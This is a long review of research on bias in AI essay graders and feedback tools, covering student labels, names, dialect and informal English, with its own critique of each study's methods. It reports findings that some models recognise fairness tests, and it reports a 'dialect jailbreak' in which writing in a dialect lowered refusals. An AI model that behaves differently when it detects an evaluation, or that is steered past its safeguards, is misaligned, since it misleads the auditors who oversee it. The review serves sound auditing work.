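All five models scored the classical version higher than the rap version, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was statistically significant. In a repeat with country music instead of classical, two models scored country slightly higher and three scored rap higher. Readers had pointed out that the web contains many claims about the mental benefits of classical music, so the first result may reflect that reputation more than any guess about the student's race. The averages also vary between runs. GPT-4o's average for the unchanged rap version rose by 1.56 points in the repeat, more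 than its original gap of 1.20 between classical and rap.

*GenAI and Equity*, a set of slides by Warr for New Mexico legislators, compares the scores given to two versions of a student's maths work. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain. In the other, she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. The prices and the working are the same, yet the average score was 97.23 for the Whole Foods version and 95.82 for the Dollar General version. The shop is irrelevant to the subtraction, so a real gap would clearly be a bias. However, the slides give neither the model nor the number of runs, and a gap of 1.4 points could be chance.

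Hardy (2026) gives an example in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a paper mainly about how well models score short answers. In May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade writing twice, changing one word in the prompt from "White" to "Black". ChatGPT gave the "White" student 1 point out of 2 and commented on "several" spelling and grammar errors. It gave the "Black" student 0 points and commented on "numerous" errors.

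Hardy ran each version only once, because a teacher may also generate only one response. The comparison is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of bias. If ChatGPT gave this text a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time, whatever the label, the "White" student would score higher in a quarter of such pairs and the "Black" student in another quarter.

A larger study, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (a 2026 conference summary), found that including demographic details in the prompt raised scores by about 2.2 points out of 100 on average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, both 2024 models, scored writing about personal growth by 652 adolescents, with and without these details and with and without a rubric. The rubric lowered scores by about 3.0 points on average. When the prompt included both, scores did not differ significantly from those with neither.

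The paper's figures give little support to the suggestion in its summary that newer models may be inflating marginalised students' scores to appear fair. White students' scores rose by 1.7 points when the model saw their details, about as much as Hispanic students' scores, and the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. The details seem to have made the graders more lenient in general. To find out whether the graders favour one group, the researchers would have had to give the same text two different labels.

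As reported, most of these effects are one or two points in a hundred. That could still matter near a pass mark, but it is close to the graders' own variation. The direction of the effect also changes from cue to cue, so the studies don't support a general claim that labels for disadvantaged groups lower students' scores.

### Effects on comments

The evidence is stronger for comments. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models comment on essays, and added one sentence to the prompt that labeled the student. For each label, they kept the 20 most distinctive words among those that appeared more often in comments with that label than in comments on the same essays with a contrasting label or none.

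When the prompt identified the writer as an English learner, the comments used words such as "spelling", "vocabulary" and "tense" more often, and words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. Comments for students with a learning disability used "simpler", "shorter" and "great" more, and "reasoning" and "analysis" less. Comments for Black students used "powerful" and "excellent" more, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less, than comments on the same essays labelled "White". One comment to a Hispanic student explained the rule for capitalising "I", while one to a White student asked for more specific evidence from the article.

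The researchers also measured what share of each comment consisted of a label's 20 words. Each label raised the share of its own words, from 4.9% to 8.7% for the English-learner label and from 1.0% to 2.9% for the label "Black". These increases probably overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments they then counted them in. But the word lists clearly show the change in topic from argument to grammar.

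When the prompt contained only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the same kinds of words became somewhat more common, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. Education Week (2026) noted that the study did not include the newest models.

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, comment on 600 student essays that contained gendered words. In one experiment, they swapped the gender of those words, changing "he" to "she" and "cowboys" to "cowgirls", or the reverse. In the other, they left the essay unchanged and varied whether the prompt described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

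To compare the comments, the researchers used a program to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the distance between two comments as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way. They then shuffled the comments between the groups 5,000 times to see what average distance would arise by chance.

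Changing male words to female ones in an essay shifted the comments of all six models by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, more than chance would. Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure. Du and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as gender bias, but the swapped words usually describe people in the essay and not its author, and a comment on an essay about cowgirls will naturally mention cowgirls. That could account for some of the shift, though it doesn't explain why only one direction of change had an effect.

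The description of the writer changed GPT-5 mini's comments by 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4o mini's by 0.62 and Llama 3 8B's by 1.19. It had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models. The description combined a name, a pronoun and a type of school, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

A distance shows that comments differ but not how, so Du and colleagues also read a selection. They concluded that comments to girls were warmer but more controlling, with instructions such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while boys got more suggestions that began with phrases like "You could". They also counted the phrases in GPT-4o mini's comments that left the choice to the writer, and found 28.0 per 100 words for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for the neutral student at the mixed school. The gap between boys and girls is small, and the neutral student got the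 fewest. There is therefore little evidence that models are more controlling towards girls, although the evidence that some models change their comments is solid.

A label can also change the reasons a model gives for a score. *Feedback or Filtering?*, a companion to the study of 652 adolescents, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2 explain their scores with and without details of the writer's identity. Adding the details shifted the emphasis of the explanations from emotional insight to grammar and structure. One model praised a blunt remark as honest when the writer was anonymous, but treated it as a sign of disengagement when it had the writer's details. This one case could be random variation, but the overall shift is based on hundreds of explanations.

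### How a comment can do harm when the score is the same

Two students might write the same essay and both get 3 out of 5. The essay's main weakness is that it makes claims without evidence. The grader asks one student for a quotation from the article to support the second paragraph, but praises the other's powerful voice and corrects two spellings. If both students follow the comments, the first revises the argument and the second only corrects the spelling. Their scores may then differ on the next essay, but a test that compared their scores on the first would not detect the difference in feedback.

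Too much praise can therefore harm students by leaving out what they need to know. Controlling comments may also do harm. Du and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, in which people stay motivated when they feel competent and free to make choices. A student who gets only orders has less practice in deciding how to improve a text and may come to see writing as following rules. Tan and colleagues cite research in which students became discouraged when feedback implied a lack of trust in their ability to improve.

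These harms are plausible but have not yet been measured, because neither study gave the comments to students and followed their progress. Some tailoring of comments to the student may also be good teaching. An English learner, for example, may well want help with verb tenses. Tan and colleagues object to models that assume from a label that a student needs grammar help, whatever the essay is like, and then comment less on the argument. They do not argue that models should ignore who the student is.

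A teacher is unlikely to notice the differences, because they are hard to see in any one comment and become clear only across hundreds of essays, according to The Hechinger Report. Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers often pass AI comments on to students with few changes.

### The strongest evidence against a name effect

The best recent test of names found almost no effect on decisions. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applications, loan applications and medical triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two with openly published weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

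They wanted to check a result from Martin Lukk's earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some minority applicants when ranking applicants side by side. If that reversal were general, an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by switching between rating and ranking.

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 names, five for every combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones and female names against male ones for each field and type of question. With that many comparisons, one or two would usually look significant by chance, so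 the researchers applied a standard correction, after which none remained significant.

The largest consistent sign of an effect favoured Black applicants. In hiring, Black names raised the rating by 0.047 points on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). Lending showed a similar increase of 0.045 points, and triage showed almost none. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. When they turned it on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

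A finding of no effect is only useful if the method could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this with planted disparities. They added a gap of known size to the triage rankings and tested whether their usual analysis detected it.

| Planted gap | Gap the analysis found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
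| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably finds gaps of 0.25 or more. For the two smaller gaps, the estimate is about right, but the interval includes zero, so the analysis would have missed them. Most of the effects in the aid study were in that smaller range.

The researchers therefore also used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. They set that size in advance to match the effects Lukk had reported, 0.090 of a rating point and 0.067 of a place in the ranking. In hiring, the data rule out a difference between Black and White names of more than 0.084 of a point in ratings, and a penalty of more than 0.052 of a place in rankings. The ranking result needed 12,000 extra ranked applications, which the researchers report adding after they saw their first estimate. In lending and triage, the ranking data are too imprecise to rule out a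 penalty of the size Lukk found.

The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 of a place. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. Order within a list doesn't matter when a model scores one essay at a time, but a teacher who asks a model to rank a class's essays could run into the same problem.

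The study also shows how easily a counterfactual test can go wrong. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, Black names at first seemed to lower applicants' scores by 0.32 of a point. The researchers then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications more often than it had White names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. An auditor who assigns names unevenly across a set of essays can find a bias that the grader does not have.

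### When the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models, in a separate session, what each request was for. When a request showed four identical applications under four names, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when the question was multiple choice. The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every case. An auditor who relied on this design would therefore find no bias, even if the models treated ordinary applications unfairly.

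The study doesn't support the conclusion that the models hide a prejudice when they notice a test. The models also tied every set in which the four identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those sets fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are the right answer for equal applications, so such a test gives no information about bias in either direction.

To avoid this, the researchers mixed the names with applications of differing quality and balanced them so that each group appeared equally often at each level. The models then identified the request as a fairness test, without being asked, only 2% of the time, and 0% of the time when applications were shown singly. The multiple-choice version gave much higher figures, but it overstates recognition because it also flagged 74% of sets that contained no difference in race or gender. The result for single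 applications is reassuring for tests of essay graders, which normally show one essay at a time. A test may be easier to recognise when the prompt explicitly describes the student as Black, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not try.

None of the tasks was grading, which is the main limit on applying their results to schools. An essay gives a grader much more room for judgment than a job application, which lists qualifications. The 36 profiles were also synthetic, and the only cue was a name. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their conclusions may not extend to race or gender conveyed by dialect or by a direct statement. They did not check how strongly each model associated the names with a group, so a weak response to names could mean that the models treat groups equally or that they barely link the names to them.

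### One cue can give the wrong answer

That last doubt has some support. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same demographic group. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Each prompt asked for advice that should not depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The cue was a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation by someone from the group or, for race, African American English.

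When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of prompts that said the user was Black. It did so for 9% to 36% of prompts that instead gave a name common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. Tests that use names therefore give a fairly weak signal of race, at least to this model.

The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. For each of the nine combinations of task and model, the researchers worked out which group each cue favoured and used the group favoured by most cues as the reference. A test with only one cue disagreed with this reference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. In eight of the nine combinations, for both race and gender, at least two cues favoured different groups by more than chance would explain.

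The majority of cues may be wrong, so a cue that disagrees with it may be the one that matters most in practice. These percentages also include cues with almost no effect, whose direction means little. If coin tosses decided the direction of seven cues, about 34% of them would be in the minority on average. The figure for race is close to that, which suggests that the cues have very little common direction. The figure for gender shows somewhat more agreement.

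Results from names rarely differed from the majority result, while results from dialect differed in six of the nine combinations for race. Dialect affected answers without any sign that the model had identified the user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet its answers differed more between dialects than those of the other two models. A model may react to the wording itself, and a test that only changes the name can't detect that. Tonneau and colleagues recommend that auditors use several realistic cues and report the result for each instead of a single average.

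Like Vohra and Ravikiran's study, this one did not involve grading, and giving salary advice is very different from scoring an essay. But its finding that cues are not interchangeable helps explain why "Black", "inner-city school" and a taste for rap music had different effects in the education studies.

### With and without student records

These tests are most informative for a school that sends student records to the model, because a label in a test prompt closely resembles a field in a record. The model can receive this information without a teacher typing it in, since, as Tan and colleagues point out, feedback tools may connect to learning management systems, which can hold a student's demographic details, learning needs and past achievement. A school that sends records should expect the comments to change with them, as happened with all four models in Tan and colleagues' study and half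 of those that Du and colleagues tested. It has less reason to expect a particular change in scores, because the studies of scores are small or old and disagree about the direction. A counterfactual test of the school's own grader, using its own records, would settle the question better than any of these studies.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results are the best guide for a school that sends a model students' names but no other details about them. The results suggest that a large penalty for Black names is unlikely in current models. Such a penalty can't be ruled out in grading, though, because nobody has run a test of the same size and quality there. The school can also remove the names, since a grader doesn't need them to judge an essay.

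If a school sends the grader neither names nor records, a label test does not reflect how the school uses it. Finding no bias in such a test would be no evidence that the grader is fair, because the test does not cover cues in the essay itself, such as the student's dialect or a mention of family, music or shops.

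## Same content, different English

An essay without a name or a student record still contains the writer's English. Testing whether a grader reacts to that English is harder than swapping a name, because the auditor has to reword the whole text without changing its meaning.

### One message in two guises

Sociolinguists have studied this problem since 1960 with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. In the strictest form, one person records both versions, so only the language variety can explain a difference in the ratings. Using this technique, researchers found that Americans recognise speakers of African American English as Black more often than chance would predict and attach racial stereotypes to them, even when nobody has mentioned race.

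Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models. They put a tweet in African American English into an unfinished sentence of the form "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various words as the next one. Then they did the same with a translation of the tweet into standard English, in which "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". For any word x, the link with the dialect is

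association of x = average of log [P(x after the dialect text) / P(x after the standard text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after a dialect tweet and 0.2% after its translation, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model links the word with the dialect. A logarithm of zero means no link. The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets and several wordings of the sentence, since small changes of wording can affect a model's predictions. People who speak different dialects may also write about different things, so the researchers ran the test on unpaired tweets too, and the results broadly agreed.

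Translating a tweet into standard English also removes casual spelling such as "cus", and a model might respond negatively to sloppy text rather than to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested features of the dialect one at a time, including the habitual "be", "ain't" and "finna" (about to). Each feature evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others, and texts with more of these features evoked stronger stereotypes. The researchers also report evidence that a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, does not explain the results.

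### What human feedback changed

The words came from a series of studies, run between 1933 and 2012, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe racial groups. Hofmann and colleagues asked models about Black people directly and also measured which adjectives the models linked with the dialect. These are the top five for three models that are now old:

| Model | About Black people, when asked | About speakers of the dialect |
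|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not GPT-3, with human feedback, a kind of post-training. The researchers measured the models' views using adjectives rated from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the stated view of Black people improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while the view of dialect speakers went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Across the study's twelve models, the associations with the dialect were most similar to the human stereotypes of 1933 and more negative than any recorded in the human studies.

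In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of two models, post-training corrected the answers about Black people but left the response to the dialect about the same. They conclude that feedback teaches models to hide their racism, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of two models supports. One likely reason for the difference is that developers know to look for open racism and had no measures against the covert kind. Larger models understood the dialect better than small ones did, yet showed more prejudice against its speakers.

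The associations also affected decisions. When the researchers had the models match speakers to jobs, the occupations least associated with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also judged the dialect's speakers to have lower IQs.

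A tweet contains no evidence of guilt, so these models had almost nothing except style to judge by. A model might give style less weight when it has real evidence, and an essay contains a great deal of evidence about its own quality. The size of the effect in the trials is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on a grade.

### Newer models and the effect of naming a dialect

Kondapally and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. This is a little closer to grading than completing a sentence about a person, because the models were scoring a text. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard English version higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The gap was largest for traits that a writing teacher might care about. For "articulation" it was 0.59 to 0.69 standard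 deviations, compared with less than 0.2 for "determination".

The gaps mostly grew when the models received both versions side by side. The increase averaged about half in DeepSeek-V3, but Kondapally and colleagues found it less consistent in other versions of Llama. A teacher who asks a model to rank a class's essays may therefore get more dialect bias than one who asks it to score each essay separately.

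In a side-by-side comparison, naming the dialect increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, whereas it should have reduced bias if models are less biased when a prompt mentions a group openly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the same pattern in German, where telling a model that someone speaks a dialect produced more bias than showing it the dialect. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the affected models include GPT-5, so the problem is not limited to the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

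These results do not strictly contradict the earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the later studies named a way of speaking, and developers have worked much harder on models' output about Black people than on their output about Bavarian. A school that adds a note such as "this student speaks a dialect", hoping for more understanding, could make the bias worse.

### Race or prestige

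African American English differs from standard English both in who speaks it and in its prestige, so comparing the two can't show which difference a model reacts to. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, at Dalhousie University in Canada, addressed this by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English is associated with Black speakers but has high prestige in Nigeria, where educated people and the national news media use it. If a model marked down only African American English and Pidgin, it would seem to be reacting to low prestige. If it also marked down Nigerian Standard English, race or nationality would be a more likely cause.

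Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties of English, and gave them to ten open-weight models. Each model judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, and the researchers measured how strongly it linked the speaker with adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady". Across more than half a million scored observations, the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

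Housing was a natural choice because there is strong evidence of human bias there. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah told Smith (2026) about American experiments in which landlords offered fewer viewings and less information to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income. Abdullah also said that the bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, not in the text it produces, and that ordinary output tests will therefore miss it.

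Whether a shift in probabilities changes a grade depends on how close the model is to choosing another score. In an invented example, a model gives a standard English essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and gives the dialect version 52% and 48%. Software that always takes the most likely score returns a 4 for both, so the scores don't show the bias. If the first essay had started at 54% and 46%, the same shift of eight percentage points would have lowered the dialect version's score by a full point. A bias in the probabilities can therefore change the scores of students near a boundary without affecting most others. An auditor who looks only at final scores can still detect it, but needs many essays.

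### Sounding like a group and claiming to belong to it

Haq and Saldías compared the two kinds of cue in more than 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. In some requests the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others the user made no such claim but wrote in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

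Qwen never refused anyone, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White. When the cue was dialect instead, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that users get around a model's safety training by writing in a group's dialect instead of saying they belong to it.

Their own counts suggest that refusals fell mostly because the dialect prompts left out the sentence about the user's identity. Of the 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright, and the rest were evasions, such as a request to see the full prompt. Out of roughly 2,200 requests of each kind, Gemma evaded 630 from users who claimed to be Black, 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English with no claim of identity. The missing sentence doesn't seem to explain everything, though, because Gemma evaded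 only 16 requests in Singapore English.

The other effects were tiny. On a measure of how closely a reply matched the Wikipedia text, the label "Black" lowered the score by 0.008 relative to "White", and the dialect lowered it by 0.003 relative to standard English. Replies to dialect users were also slightly more negative. The researchers represented each dialect with a single sentence, which they wrote with a model's help. The one in African American English contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". Any of the dialect effects could come from the wording of that sentence rather than from the dialect.

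The three studies, by Hofmann and colleagues, Abdullah and Orji, and Haq and Saldías, show that a person's English affects how models describe speakers, choose tenants or reply to requests. None of them tested grading, so they don't show whether it also affects scores when a model applies a rubric to a piece of work.

### Closer to a grade

In Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, GPT-4 rated news texts for professionalism from 1 to 10. It gave lower scores to versions in Nigerian English and described their local features as "informalities" or "errors". A biased grader would do much the same, but the test used four texts and an old model.

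A University of Washington study used speech, as the original matched-guise experiments did. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* that models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. Part of such a gap might be fair in a test of pronunciation, but not in a test of knowledge.

A model can also lower a grade because it misunderstands the answer, even if it is not biased against the writer. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, the same multiple-choice questions in standard and African American English. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities, but barely changed on logic puzzles. Translation errors may explain some of the drop, because a language model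 translated the questions and the meaning was intact in 93.7% of cases when they were translated back. The remedy for misunderstanding is better comprehension, which Hofmann and colleagues found in larger models.

### Graders told to ignore style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) test grading most directly, in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 good answers in standard academic English, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then reworded every answer in three ways. One version had grammar and spelling mistakes, one was informal, and one imitated a second-language writer, with phrases such as "2x is becoming 8". The content was supposed to stay the same.

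Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The prompt included a rubric about correctness and completeness, the instruction "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and a similar instruction about informal and non-standard English.

The essays lost points anyway. These are the average losses compared with the original version:

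| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Second-language phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses are statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant result among twelve comparisons was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 of a point from mathematics answers with second-language phrasing. Both models took more points off essays for a casual tone than for errors, so a model that grades misspelled essays fairly may still be unfair to a writer whose English is correct but conversational.

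Each comparison used only 20 essays, but chance is a smaller concern than whether those essays represent real student writing. Scores were whole numbers, and the reported average and effect size for Llama's informal essays imply that at least 16 of the 20 lost exactly two points. Such regularity may mean that Llama treats informal essays almost as a lower category of work, or that the 20 essays were much alike, since the same few people wrote and reworded them, probably in the same way. Real students' writing varies far more, and few students write like "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

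The larger doubt is whether the content stayed the same. Rewording rarely changes the content of a solved equation, but turning a careful argument into slang can remove a qualification or a link between two claims, and a grader that noticed would be right to deduct marks. Jadhav and colleagues scored the original answers themselves, but no human graded the reworded ones. If independent teachers had scored both versions for content alone and found no difference, the case that the models are biased would be nearly complete. If the teachers had also taken half a point off the reworded answers, only the part of the models' deduction beyond that half point would count as machine bias.

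The reassuring result for mathematics is also limited, because all the answers were correct and therefore easy to grade. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of them in any style, and the models' mathematics scores had no correlation with the human ones. The risk is greater when an explanation is half right and the grader has to decide whether clumsy wording shows a clumsy idea, but this experiment had no such answers. It therefore doesn't show that machine grading is safe for mathematics, and the recommendation by Jadhav and colleagues to limit machine grading to objective subjects rests partly on an easy test.

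Many writing rubrics give marks for a suitable register, meaning a level of formality that fits the occasion, and under such a rubric a deduction for slang is proper. Here it was not, because the prompt explicitly told the models not to score style, and they did not follow that instruction. A school that wants to reward register can ask for two scores, one for the argument and one for the language, and check whether the argument score still falls when only the language changes.

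### What the instruction can and cannot do

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that careful prompting gives a false sense of fairness. They show that telling the models to ignore style did not remove the penalty for informal writing. But every model received that instruction every time, so nobody knows how large the penalty would have been without it. Llama might have taken three points off an informal essay without the instruction and two with it. Repeating the test without the two sentences of instruction would measure the difference, and any school can do this with its own grader.

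Kondapally and colleagues compared prompts with and without a request for fair treatment. The request reduced dialect bias in most cases, but the effect depended on the exact wording and varied from run to run. Adding such a request takes almost no effort, so a grading prompt may as well include one, as long as nobody treats its presence as proof that the grader follows it.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the penalties to training text that links casual language with poor content, but they did not test that explanation. They found the same order of penalties for essays in models from two companies, so a quirk of one company's training is a less likely cause. They did not test African American English, which is distinct from informal English and has its own formal uses. The strongest evidence about grading therefore concerns styles other than dialect, and the effects of dialect are better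 documented in other tasks.

### A taste for machine-written prose

Models that mark down casual writing may also favour writing like their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers in a programming course. Three researchers and a language model scored the comments against a rubric. The researchers preferred o1's comments on average, though one assistant often wrote the best ones. The model gave its own comments even higher scores. The paper also describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated feedback from GPT-3.5 more favourably than human experts did.

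A grader that is generous to everybody will also overrate machine text. It shows a preference for machine text only if it exceeds human graders' scores by more on machine text than on human text. These studies also concern feedback, not student essays, so the evidence for a preference in essay grading is indirect. It is consistent with the finding, mentioned earlier, that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

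Human readers may share this preference, at least when they follow a rubric. In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean undergraduates scored essays by students and by four models. Out of 100 points, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44. Spelling conventions and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap, and every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students came first, or tied for first, on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. The size of the gap means little, because there were only six student essays and the readers had helped write the rubric. The breakdown is more useful because it shows how points for polish can outweigh points for ideas.

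*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also found that model-written essays can match or beat students' grades, and interprets this as a sign of how much of a rubric describes features that models produce well. An auditor who finds high scores for machine prose therefore has to check whether the preference came from the grading model or the rubric. Human scores on the same essays can settle this, but only if the auditor examines human-written and machine-written essays separately. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated essays that were about half human-written and half machine-written, and a model-based measure correlated with their ratings at 70%. But a correlation mostly reflects the order of the essays, so it could miss a small bonus for machine prose.

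The two preferences combine to disadvantage students who write without help. A second-language writer with a sound argument may lose about a point for phrasing, as in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues. Asking a chatbot to improve the English would probably recover the point without improving the argument. A classmate who lost the same point but obeyed the school's ban on such tools would not recover it. Where grades are relative, as when students compete for a limited number of places, even a fluent writer who works alone may fall behind others who had a model polish their prose.

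A school can measure this on its own grader. The school would take a few dozen essays that students wrote under supervision, have a model correct only the language, and ask teachers to confirm that the arguments are unchanged. If the grader then gives the corrected essays higher scores for argument, it is rewarding polish that the rubric does not ask for, and the increase shows how many points a student loses by writing unaided.

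## Machine and human scores compared on real student essays

Reworded essays isolate the effect of a writer's English, but real students' essays differ in grammar, length, argument and topic all at once, and a school needs to know how a grader treats such essays. Many researchers therefore use essays from real tests and classes. They have a model score each essay, compare its score with a trained rater's, and split the results by the writers' race, gender or first language.

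The model receives only the essay, so a student's group can affect the score only through the text. But the groups' essays may also differ in quality, which makes a score gap much harder to interpret here than in a counterfactual test.

### The essay collections

Most of the evidence comes from three collections. PERSUADE 2.0 contains more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, each with a human score from 1 to 6. It also records gender and race and, for most topics, whether the student was an English learner, came from a low-income family or had a disability. About half the essays respond to articles the students had read. The others, called independent essays, are not based on any reading.

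ASAP 2.0 has about 24,000 essays of the same kind and shares some topics with PERSUADE, so findings from the two are not fully independent. TOEFL11 has 12,100 essays from the 2006–2007 TOEFL test, 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. Its human ratings are only low, medium or high.

Average human scores already differ by racial and ethnic group. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, report averages of 3.20 for Asian students, 3.10 for White, 2.80 for Hispanic and 2.58 for Black students in their training sample from the reading-based half of PERSUADE. A machine that copied the raters exactly would show the same differences, so it is more useful to test whether its scores depart from theirs more for one group than for another.

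### GPT-4o and Asian American students

The best-known result of this kind is from 2024, when Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o, now an old model, score 13,121 independent essays from PERSUADE. They gave it the human raters' rubric but no scored examples, and shared their unpublished findings with The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. On average, it scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the raters did (3.2 versus 4.3), and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

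Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra loss, which The Hechinger Report puts at a quarter of a point. The article raises the possibility that Asian American students lost more because they were the strongest writers in the set and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three.

Some arithmetic shows that this could be enough. Suppose GPT-4o responded only to quality but compressed the scale, so that each extra human point added just 0.7 of a machine point:

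predicted machine average = 2.8 + 0.7 × (human average − 3.7)

| Human average | Predicted machine average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 3.7 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| 4.3 | 3.22 | 1.08 |
| 5.0 | 3.71 | 1.29 |

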